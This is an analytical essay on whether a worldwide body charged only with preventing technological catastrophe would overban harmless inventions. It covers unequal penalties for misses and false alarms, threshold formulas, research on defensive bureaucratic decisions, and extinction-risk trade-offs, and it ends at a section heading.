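# Would an Enforcer Charged Only with Preventing Catastrophe Ban Too Much? Unequal Penalties for Error and the Duty to Weigh Lost Benefits

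## The proposed enforcer and the claim that it would ban too much

Some writers on catastrophic risk have considered giving a single worldwide body the power to stop dangerous technologies before anyone can use them. In its simplest form, this enforcer's only task is to decide which technologies and lines of research could cause a catastrophe and to ban them. One objection concerns the incentives that so narrow a task would create. If the world blames the enforcer for every danger it lets through, but never for stopping a useful invention, the enforcer has reason to ban many harmless things along with the dangerous ones.

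### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for powers of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but so far no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful.

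His main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that world, the few people in any population who would destroy a city whatever the punishment would be able to do so. Bostrom generalises from such cases to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people act from very diverse motives. Devastation means that at least 15 percent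 of the world's population dies, or that global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

On his account, general protection would require two capacities. The first is preventive policing that almost never fails to stop an individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. His most vivid example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious activity, and an officer reviews the feed. The second is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement even when it conflicts with their vital interests. Policing alone would not help if the danger came from a government that gained by striking first, or from one that refused to police its own citizens.

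With both in place, Bostrom expects that science and technology could safely continue even in a vulnerable world. He rejects a general halt to technological development, which he thinks would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. An enforcer that stopped a large amount of harmless invention would therefore fail by his standards too.

Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of the two capacities, partly because people already know them well. He adds that this does not imply that the arguments against them are weak. Near the end he acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and silence unpopular opinions, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would expose its mistakes. Such a government might also suffer from "bureaucratic sclerosis". This last point is close to the worry about excessive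 bans, but he does not develop it.

The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats the worldwide surveillance state as Bostrom's plan. Readers who commented on the essay objected that Bostrom analyses these powers more than he recommends them. The essay's author replied that Bostrom's summary calls ubiquitous surveillance necessary for general protection against some inventions. Both have a point, because Bostrom does say that general protection would require such surveillance, but he leaves open whether the protection would justify it.

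The enforcer's narrow task also has a basis in his paper. The global capacity he has in mind would prevent great-power wars, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate "potential black-ball technologies" and manage the worst cases in which many actors together ruin a resource they share. It need not make states cooperate on many other issues. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a guardian with wider duties. This machine, somewhat more intelligent than people, would watch over the world for up to 200 years and block technologies that threatened its goals, which would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. The Nanny would therefore give some weight to a medical invention, whereas the enforcer's task gives such an invention none.

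### Classification comes before enforcement

Surveillance and treaties can stop people from doing a forbidden thing only after someone has decided what to forbid. The software in the Panopticon needs a description of suspicious activity. Bostrom himself asks, of any policing scheme, whether its officers could tell dangerous actions from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. To classify a technology as dangerous, in the sense that matters here, is to place it in a banned or restricted category. (Marking government information as secret is a separate practice, secrecy classification.)

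In the simplest version of the urn, classification is impossible because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom then supposes that the balls also have textures that correlate with colour, so that someone drawing carefully gets some clues in advance. The difficulty is how good those clues are. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new thermonuclear bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in it would contribute nothing. These were expert judgements about particular devices shortly before use, whereas an enforcer would have to judge whole lines of research years ahead.

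In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game that shows which inventions lead to which, and locate the black balls while they are still in the urn. He argues that the debate over Bostrom's paper has largely passed over this step, which he treats as a prerequisite for adding oversight or restricting research. He concedes that a comprehensive map is far off, so an enforcer that began work soon would have to do without one.

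Even an accurate account of which technologies are dangerous would go out of date, because a technology's destructive power depends on what surrounds it, as Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws, and whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on its hosts' immune systems. A ban that was right at first could become unnecessary once a defence was developed. The enforcer would then have to reconsider the ban, with little to gain by doing so. Nielsen hopes for surveillance that would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people free to develop most science and technology, but he does not yet offer a design.

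In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the training of AI models worldwide. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they recommend a conservative limit because one set too high could do enormous harm. The prohibition would cover new runs at the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a model already in public use, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the agreement's downsides and judge it worth bearing.

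Their caution does not show that such a coalition would ban too much, because a planner who weighed every benefit fairly might still choose a low limit if the possible harm were large enough. The objection to the enforcer is about caution that comes instead from what the decision-maker stands to suffer.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a laboratory builds a cheap benchtop machine that breeds viruses to attack drug-resistant bacteria. Hospitals want it for infections that no antibiotic can cure. Some virologists believe a skilled user could adapt it to breed a virus that spreads among people, and others believe the biology rules this out. The enforcer has to decide whether to ban the machine before anyone knows who is right.

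| | The machine is dangerous | The machine is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The enforcer permits it** | Miss: someone may breed a pandemic virus | Correct: patients recover |
| **The enforcer bans it** | Correct: no one gets the chance | False alarm: patients die of curable infections |

A miss is permitting something that turns out to be dangerous, and a false alarm is restricting something safe. The forgone benefits of a ban are the good that the technology would have done, which here includes curing patients. They also include protection against other dangers. For example, if a terrorist released an engineered bacterium, the machine might supply the treatment.

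Overclassification means restricting more than a fair weighing of harms and benefits would justify. It differs from a false alarm, because banning the machine could have been right if the evidence had pointed to a serious chance of a pandemic, even though the machine later proved harmless. Overclassification shows up when the enforcer regularly bans things whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

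Statisticians call the two mistakes "type I" and "type II" errors, but which is which depends on the starting assumption. A type I error is rejecting a starting assumption that is true. For a regulator who assumes that a drug does not work until trials show that it does, approving a useless drug is a type I error. For an engineer who designs an alarm on the assumption that all is well, a false alarm is a type I error. Writers on regulation follow both conventions, so this report uses "miss" and "false alarm" instead.

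A miss is also easier to detect than a false alarm, because the harm it causes is usually obvious. After a false alarm, nobody runs the machine, so nobody collects the evidence that it was safe, and patients who die of resistant infections have no way of knowing that a ban played a part.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that the enforcer would ban too much rests on four premises:

1. Misses bring the enforcer punishment.
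2. False alarms bring it none.
3. The enforcer responds to penalties.
4. Nothing later corrects its false alarms.

The first three premises imply that the enforcer faces no penalty for banning a borderline technology but risks one for permitting it. It will therefore ban whenever it has any doubt, however large the lost benefits. If the penalties are less unequal, the excess of bans is smaller, and a short formula gives its size. The fourth premise makes the excess last, so wrongful bans accumulate over the decades. The conclusion is that the enforcer will persistently overclassify.

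In 2026, the economics website Econlib plainly stated the first three premises under the name "asymmetric accountability". One of its examples is the American airport security agency. A screener who lets an attacker through faces ruin, because investigators can trace the failure to a person. If the same screener delays 10,000 innocent passengers, they grumble and move on. Econlib attributes the resulting caution to rational self-protection and concludes that better staff or training would not fix it. The article illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how large the bias is.

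Each premise can be challenged when applied to the enforcer. The first does not cover the worst case, because if the enforcer missed a threat that killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame it. It could be punished only for smaller disasters and near misses. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent, however, would leave many survivors who could hold an inquiry.

The second premise looks weakest when someone who bears the losses notices them. The patients in the example cannot tell what they have lost, but the company that built the machine can, and it can lobby and sue. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* itself predicts that powerful groups would capture a global state and shape its rules to their advantage, and that the state would develop dangerous weapons for its own use. If so, the enforcer might restrict outsiders too much while restricting itself and its allies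 too little.

The same essay supports the third premise by remarking, without data, that federal bureaucracies would rather avoid blame than do the most good. It also suggests a separate reason the enforcer might ban too much. Rulers find a static society easier to control than a growing one, as Europe's feudal landholders discovered when merchants and industrialists grew rich and demanded political influence. A global state might therefore suppress harmless inventions to keep its power, even if nobody ever punished it for failing to prevent a catastrophe.

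A machine whose only goal was to prevent catastrophe would choose much as a frightened official does, even if it had no fear of blame. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) warned against assuming that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, would share the rigidity of large human bureaucracies or their habit of expanding their own powers. A superintelligent machine could work almost unnoticed in the background and guarantee security and little else. But with prevention as its only goal, it would still give forgone benefits no weight, except where they helped to prevent some other catastrophe. Goertzel's Nanny avoids this because its designers would have given it other goals as well.

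That exception for protective technologies matters to any enforcer serious about preventing catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* compares imprecise regulation to setting aside a handful of balls to catch a black one. The larger the handful, the more likely it is to include an antidote, such as a vaccine method that could have stopped an engineered disease. One commenter on the essay replied that having an antidote is not the same as being safe, because an attacker may need to succeed only once while a defence may have to work everywhere, all the time. The reply refutes the essay's stronger suggestion that faster progress on all fronts lowers the overall risk, but not its narrower point that a careless ban can lead to deaths in the next catastrophe.

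Bostrom's paper on singletons offers the best support for the fourth premise. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and foreign technology eventually filters back in. Bostrom observes that none of this would happen under a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies as a safeguard. Formal review could also correct some ruinous policies. The AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, for example, lets its members change the training limits after it takes effect. Whether they would ever raise those limits depends, again, on incentives.

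Officials who keep state secrets, approve drugs or license reactors already make judgements of this kind, and they have left records of how those judgements turned out. Each case below tests at least one of the four premises. The fourth is the hardest to test because these institutions all work in a world of many states. If one country wrongly refuses a drug, its sale in another may reveal the mistake.

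## How penalties for each kind of error set the line between banned and permitted

Whether an enforcer bans too much depends on how much it should ban. That amount is simple to determine if the enforcer can only ban or permit, and if a ban always works.

### The socially best line

Let *p* be the probability that the benchtop virus machine is dangerous, meaning that permitting it would lead to a catastrophe. Let *H* be society's loss from permitting a dangerous machine (a miss), and let *B* be the benefits society loses by banning a safe one (a false alarm). *H* and *B* must be in the same unit, such as lives or money.

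If the enforcer permits the machine, society can expect to lose *pH*. If the enforcer bans it, society loses something only if the machine was safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. The ban is the better choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which the decision-maker restricts. It depends only on the harm ratio, *H*/*B*, society's loss from a miss divided by its loss from a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent.

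Even a perfectly fair enforcer would therefore ban many safe things. If it faced 100 machines, each with a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, it would ban them all. On average, 98 of those bans would be false alarms, although each was right given the evidence. Extinction needs separate treatment, because *H* might then be so large that the threshold would be close to zero.

### The enforcer's own line

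An enforcer that responds to penalties makes the same calculation with different quantities. Let *m* be what it suffers for a miss and *f* what it suffers for a false alarm, in lost budgets, hostile inquiries or ruined careers. To keep its own expected penalty as low as possible, it bans when

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

Society's losses no longer appear in the formula. If *f* is zero, the threshold is zero too, and the enforcer bans anything with a probability of catastrophe above zero. Hardly anyone can prove that a new technology carries no risk, so in practice the enforcer bans almost everything.

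Unequal penalties are a fault only if the penalty ratio, *m*/*f*, differs from the harm ratio. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm for both society and the enforcer, the two thresholds coincide and the enforcer bans exactly what it should. Equal penalties would then be reckless, because they would put the threshold at 50 percent and the enforcer would permit a machine with a 40 percent chance of starting a pandemic. A critic therefore has to argue that the penalties are more unequal than the harms, not just that officials suffer more for misses than for false alarms.

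One penalty ratio cannot suit every technology, because the benefits differ. Suppose a miss always does society 99 units of harm. For a medical device worth 10 units, the right threshold is about 9 percent, and for a toy worth a tenth of a unit, it is about 0.1 percent. An enforcer with a fixed penalty ratio of 99 would apply a 1 percent threshold to both, which is too strict for the device and too lax for the toy. To get both right, its penalty for a false alarm would have to grow with the value of the technology it banned.

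### A thousand proposals

Suppose that 1,000 proposals reach the enforcer. Ten have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, 90 have a 0.5 percent chance and 900 have a 0.05 percent chance. A false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, so society does best when the enforcer bans only proposals with more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A fair enforcer bans the ten riskiest proposals and permits the other 990.

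Now suppose the enforcer's penalty for a miss is 9,999 times its penalty for a false alarm. Its threshold for banning drops to 0.01 percent. Even the safest group's risk is above that, so the enforcer bans all 1,000.

The 990 extra bans do prevent some harm. Society could have expected 0.45 catastrophes from the 90 middling proposals and another 0.45 from the 900 safest. Each catastrophe does 99 units of harm, so the bans avoid an expected 89.1 units. But on average 989.1 of the 990 proposals would have been safe, so society also loses 989.1 units of expected benefit and ends up about 900 units worse off.

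The same arithmetic gives the results for other penalty ratios:

| Penalty ratio | Threshold | Proposals banned | Expected benefits | Expected harm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0 | 998.6 | 138.6 | 860 |
| 99 | 1% | 10 | 989.1 | 89.1 | 900 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 100 | 899.6 | 44.6 | 855 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An enforcer with a penalty ratio of 9 bans nothing, so the first row also describes a world without an enforcer. The fair enforcer improves on that world by 40 units. An enforcer with a ratio of 999 does slightly worse than no enforcer, and one with a ratio of 9,999 eliminates all the value of invention. But the penalties need not match the harms exactly, since any ratio between 19 and 199 leads to the same ten bans in this example.

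These numbers are invented, and the collapse in the last row happens because most of the proposals carry a very small risk. The example also holds the list of proposals fixed, although a strict test might deter some bad proposals.

Hidden mistakes can produce an effective penalty ratio nearly as large as 9,999, even when the law sets penalties in proportion to the harms. Suppose the penalties are 99 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and every miss is discovered but only one false alarm in 100 is. The enforcer's expected penalty for a false alarm is then 0.01, which makes the effective ratio 9,900, and it bans all 1,000 proposals.

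### What could hold the enforcer back

An enforcer that faces no penalty for false alarms still has to define what it is banning, inspect laboratories and defend the ban in court. If the burden of this work is *c*, the enforcer bans only when *pm* is greater than *c*, so its threshold is *c*/*m* instead of zero. But the amount of work doesn't depend on the benefits at stake. The enforcer might ban a life-saving machine because only one factory makes it, and leave alone a dangerous technique that thousands of people could use at home. Workload restrains the enforcer only where technologies are legal until someone bans them. Where inventors need permission first, approving a technology takes work, and an overloaded office can ban one by not reviewing the application.

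Professional pride may work better. Suppose that either mistake takes *W* from officials' self-respect, whether or not anybody finds out. With no outside penalty for false alarms, the threshold becomes *W* / (*m* + 2*W*). If *m*, the disgrace over a miss, is nine times *W*, the threshold is about 9 percent. If it is 9,998 times *W*, the threshold is back at 0.01 percent, so pride has the least effect where the outside penalty is most severe. Some evidence suggests that pride is not a strong restraint in ordinary offices either. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022), a survey of 144 German public finance managers, found no significant direct link between their motivation to serve the public and how often they made decisions to protect themselves, though a sample that small could have missed a modest effect.

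Officials who raise too many alarms may also lose people's trust. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that critics blame the American intelligence agencies for false positives as well as false negatives, so false alarms do not always go unpunished. However, an agency that predicts an attack will look foolish if the date passes quietly, whereas a ban prevents the activity that would have shown whether the ban was needed. The enforcer would be more likely to lose credibility gradually, as governments came to think that most of its bans were silly and stopped enforcing them.

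Economists have modelled complaints in more detail than any other restraint. In many government offices, the client is the one who notices a wrongful refusal. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) studies what happens when supervisors rely on clients to report mistakes. In its model, an official decides whether a client qualifies for a benefit, such as the right to stay in a country. The client wants the benefit whether or not he qualifies, so he complains if he is wrongly refused but keeps quiet if he is wrongly approved. A supervisor investigates some of the cases, always finds the right answer in those, and penalises the official if she was wrong.

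Suppose the official is 90 percent sure that a client does not qualify, and her supervisor investigates every complaint but only one approval in ten. If she refuses, she has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the client complains and she is penalized. If she approves, she has a 90 percent chance of being wrong but only a 10 percent chance of being checked, so her risk of a penalty is 9 percent. She therefore does better to approve the client against her own judgement. These inspection rates are the efficient ones under the simplest cost assumption that Prendergast uses, and they lead the official to approve every client unless she is completely certain that the client does not qualify.

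Her employer can counter this by making refusals safer for her. It ignores some justified complaints, checks approvals more, and delays decisions until officials are surer. In Prendergast's numerical example, when officials' information is only just good enough to be worth collecting, supervisors leave about 30 percent of justified complaints uninvestigated. Such an organisation investigates more cases overall and corrects fewer mistakes. It also refuses clients more often than it would under ideal oversight. An office can therefore seem unfriendly to applicants because its managers are trying to offset officials' temptation to please applicants.

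Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion about officials who want to do good but also care what others think of them. Her example is an American state commission that regulates electricity prices. The electricity company knows its true costs, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The company threatens to publicise the mistake if the regulator is wrongly tough, and to stay silent if the regulator is wrongly generous. Able regulators follow their evidence, but less able ones are sometimes generous regardless of it, because the company won't expose a generous mistake. This bias grows stronger the more they care about their reputation.

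Leaver tested the idea against data on commissions and electricity companies. She predicted that regulators with longer terms would worry less about their reputation and so be readier to open a price review when a company's costs were falling. If companies were bribing regulators, longer terms should have led to fewer reviews, because a bribe buys more when the regulator stays longer. The data fitted her prediction and not the bribery theory. In her 2007 working paper, moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review where operating costs were lowest, and no increase where they were highest. Each extra year was also associated with household electricity bills that were about $20 a year lower. She adjusted for the possibility that states choose their term lengths for related reasons, but the terms were not randomly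 assigned.

Prendergast and Leaver both support the premise that officials respond to penalties, but the officials in their models approve too much. The direction of the bias depends on which mistake attracts attention. A company whose machine was banned would complain, but unlike the clients in these models, it might not know whether its machine was safe, and an investigator might be unable to find out. A pandemic would attract attention even if nobody complained. Complaints would therefore restrain the enforcer mainly when a company could prove its machine safe and had the money to press its complaint.

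### Do people behave this way?

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) studied a choice close to the enforcer's. They asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market, and varied the drug's expected benefits, the risk of side effects, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decision.

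Participants were more willing to accept a drug with larger benefits and smaller risks, in line with the social formula. But they were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. Accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else when such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, even though it would save many more lives than it took. Delaying a drug that is not yet on sale has the same effect as banning it until the delay ends.

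The social formula does not include whether a drug is already on sale. Part of the difference might be reasonable, since withdrawing a drug disrupts the treatment of people who rely on it, but that would not explain why feeling accountable made participants more cautious. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that two tendencies reinforce each other: people give losses more weight than equal gains, and accountable people also want to avoid blame from those a change would hurt. They hesitate to call the result a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical framework can look reasonable in another. For example, someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will use a higher harm ratio than a simple count of lives would give, and so will reject some drugs that save more people than they kill.

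Surveys of public officials suggest that self-protection is common. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) studied a large German public administration with about 20,000 managers. The invitation passed down through six levels of the hierarchy and reached an estimated 1,500 to 2,700 managers, of whom 950 replied. A decision counted as defensive if the manager passed over the best option for the organisation and picked one that protected him or her. Respondents reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive.

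Managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17 percent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. Managers reported fewer in teams that treated failure as something to learn from instead of looking for someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). This moderate link fits the idea that people respond to blame, but a statistical model that also included several other factors explained only 13 percent of the variation between managers.

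A defensive decision need not restrict anything. When Artinger and colleagues asked for examples, 35 percent of the relevant answers were about avoiding conflict, mostly with colleagues or subordinates. One manager had kept a senior employee despite expecting that person to seriously damage the team. Another 19 percent were about giving in to pressure from superiors. Artinger and colleagues note that self-protection can even lead to too much risk, as it did when investors followed the crowd before the financial crisis of 2008. The survey is therefore good evidence that officials protect themselves, but only weak evidence that they ban things as a result.

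The replies may not represent the whole administration. Artinger and colleagues suspect that superiors who feared embarrassing answers did not forward the invitation, and they consider their figures conservative. But managers with frustrations to report may have been more willing to answer. The survey also measured blame and defensive decisions at the same time, and Artinger and colleagues say it would take an experiment to establish which causes which. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues partly addressed this by collecting data in two waves. They found that defensive decisions were more common among people who felt insecure in their jobs and less common in workplaces where people felt safe to speak up.

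*Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?*, a study of culture inside one regulator, describes a situation closer to the enforcer's. Staff interviewed said that the need to protect the regulator's reputation made them afraid of failure, and one remarked that "mistakes are not forgotten". They described the organisation as cautious and averse to change, and they regarded conservative decisions as a strength and as what people expect of a regulator. Some of the caution may therefore come from a sincere view of the job and so persist even if nobody feared punishment.

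Experiments can separate these motives better than interviews, but their penalties are usually mild. *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* prompted participants to think about being accountable without changing what would happen to them. It suggests that a better test would use scenarios in which, for example, a court convicts the decision-maker if the patient dies. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, which pools earlier experiments, had too few studies of accountability to estimate its effect. Some of those studies found that accountable people took less risk for others, but one found that they took more when choosing between gains.

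People with different professional training also respond differently to accountability. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of people who worked in advertising, found that accountability made account managers and researchers rely more on market research and made creative staff rely on it less. It also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. If engineers and lawyers at the enforcer differed as much as these two groups did, the same penalty might affect them differently.

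Caution can also come from sound statistical reasoning. Rasmusen (1992) argued that if most innovations are worse than what already exists and any assessment of them contains random error, a sensible company manager rejects those that look only slightly better, because their apparent advantage is probably due to luck. An official who turns down a promising machine for this reason is estimating *p* correctly and would do so even without fearing blame. To distinguish that official from a frightened one, a researcher would need to know the real benefits and harms of what each had refused, which cannot be learned from a survey or a laboratory task.

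A survey of everyday office decisions also cannot show how officials treat very small risks. The formula assumes that they take a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe one hundredth as seriously as a 5 percent chance. If they instead treated the smaller chance as zero, they would permit the 900 safest proposals in the example, however severe a penalty they expected for a miss.

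## Whether a near-zero tolerance is right when the harm is extinction

A defender of the enforcer can accept the argument about penalties and still reject its conclusion. Unequal penalties are a fault only when they are more unequal than the harms. If a miss could end the human species, society's loss from a miss (*H*) is so much larger than its loss from a false alarm (*B*) that the right threshold is almost zero. An enforcer that nobody blames for false alarms would then set a threshold close to the right one.

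### The thousand proposals again

Suppose *H* is a million times *B*, as with an invention that would save 8,000 lives but might kill all of the about 8 billion people alive today. The threshold is then about one in a million. The ratio of *H* to *B* here counts only people now living, so it doesn't depend on any unusual view about the future.

The 1,000 proposals carry the same risks as before, from 5 percent for the ten riskiest down to 0.05 percent for the 900 safest.

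| Proposals banned | Expected benefits | Expected harm | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 998.6 | 1,400,000 | 76% |
| The 10 riskiest | 989.1 | 900,000 | 59% |
| The 100 riskiest | 899.6 | 450,000 | 36% |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The harm column counts every catastrophe separately, although extinction could happen only once. Correcting for this shrinks the figures but doesn't change the ranking, so society should still ban everything. Any harm ratio above 1,999 gives the same result. An enforcer with a penalty ratio of 9,999 eliminated all the value of invention in the earlier example, but here it decides every case correctly. It is even slightly too lenient, because it would permit a technology with a one-in-20,000 chance of ending humanity.

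### Delay against extinction

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gives a reason to make *H* far larger still. His argument at first appears to favor speed. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

But the risk of never settling them matters much more, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices are likely to delay settlement by years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who count all possible future lives should simply minimise existential risk. By the same arithmetic, a ban that delayed all progress by a year would be worthwhile if it lowered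 the risk by more than one in a billion.

The comparison applies only to delays. A ban that prevented settlement forever would itself be an existential catastrophe, like the general halt to technology that Bostrom rejects.

Bostrom reaches a different verdict for people who think extinction is bad only because of the people it kills, not because it prevents future lives. If nobody now alive could live to benefit from space settlement, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considers that loss broadly comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not the only priority. If medicine might keep some people alive long enough to benefit, those who hold this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of people dying of old age first, which makes faster technological progress valuable.

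Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through this second view for AI that far surpasses human abilities. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy when

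(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The threshold formula gives the same result, since a miss costs each person 40 years and a false alarm costs 1,360. The harm ratio is only about 0.03, even though the harm is extinction. If success added just 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom then considers the option of waiting. Safety research reduces the danger during the wait, but people go on dying at the usual rate. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of about nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months.

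These figures consider only people who already exist. In what appears to be his reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse that focus all things considered. The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing every extra year of life equally. Bostrom observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and allowing for this makes the best wait somewhat longer.

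Economic growth justifies much less risk than longer life does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people grow richer, a planner will tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones reached a similar conclusion but made an exception for AI that helps people live longer.

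Counting only existing people therefore changes the verdict for the few technologies that might save nearly everyone. The benchtop virus machine should still be banned if it would save a few thousand patients but might cause extinction.

### What a frightened public might accept

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He is predicting what the public would support, not recommending it.

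The formula would allow far more than a hundred innocent prisoners. If a city has a million people and prison is as bad as death, the formula would allow nearly a million innocent prisoners for each plotter. Anyone who rejects that result thinks something besides expected losses, such as the rights of innocent people, limits what a protector may do. Patients who die because of a ban are innocent too, although many ethical theories distinguish between withholding a cure and imprisoning someone.

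Bostrom doubts that the public would support drastic measures without such clear evidence of danger. A technology whose first failure killed everyone would provide no warning. Public pressure on the enforcer would therefore depend on the disasters people had already seen, and could be weakest where *H* is largest.

### Risks too small to measure

A threshold of one in a million is useful only if the enforcer can tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in ten million. No new technology has a long enough accident record for that. The enforcer would have to rely on scientists' calculations, which can be wrong, as they were about the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test.

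Suppose scientists calculate that the virus machine cannot cause a pandemic, but one in 1,000 calculations of this kind contains a serious flaw. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent when the calculation is flawed, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the threshold. More evidence about the machine would help only if it made the calculation more trustworthy. Almost any proposal with a conceivable route to disaster would fail the same test, and the enforcer's decisions would depend on whether anyone could imagine such a route.

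A defender who believes *H* is vast can accept this and say that banning everything is a sacrifice necessary for survival. That position is consistent as long as the bans carry no risk of extinction.

### Dangers on both sides of a ban

Let *q* be the probability that banning a technology leads to a catastrophe that the technology would have prevented, such as an outbreak of the engineered bacterium that the virus machine might treat. Permitting the machine still has an expected cost of *pH*, but a ban now costs (1 − *p*)*B* + *qH*. The ban is the better choice when

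(*p* − *q*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If *H* is vast, *B* hardly matters and the condition is approximately *p* > *q*. The size of *H* then favours whichever choice has the lower chance of extinction, whether or not that choice is a ban.

Suppose each of the 900 safest proposals has a 0.06 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, slightly above its 0.05 percent chance of causing one. Banning them all avoids 0.45 expected catastrophes but fails to prevent 0.54. With *H* at a million, society's expected loss from the bans is about 90,000 units, plus the ordinary benefits of the proposals.

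John Graham and Jonathan Wiener analysed such choices as trade-offs between risks, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the same idea to argue against the precautionary principle. In its strongest form, this principle requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that the principle forbids every option, because strict regulation and inaction both create risks. He attributes some of the principle's appeal to "system neglect", a failure to consider the wider effects of regulation.

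Most inventions do not prevent catastrophes, however, and for a toy *q* is practically zero. Bostrom accounts for this difference in his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. An enforcer that can only ban things could slow down dangerous technologies but could not speed up protective ones.

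An enforcer that cared about extinction would give *p* and *q* equal weight, but one that feared blame only for the technologies it permitted would ignore *q*. Few people would trace a pandemic's deaths to a treatment that officials banned 20 years earlier. Such an enforcer could raise the risk of extinction while avoiding every mistake that people would punish.

### Whether slower growth prolongs the danger

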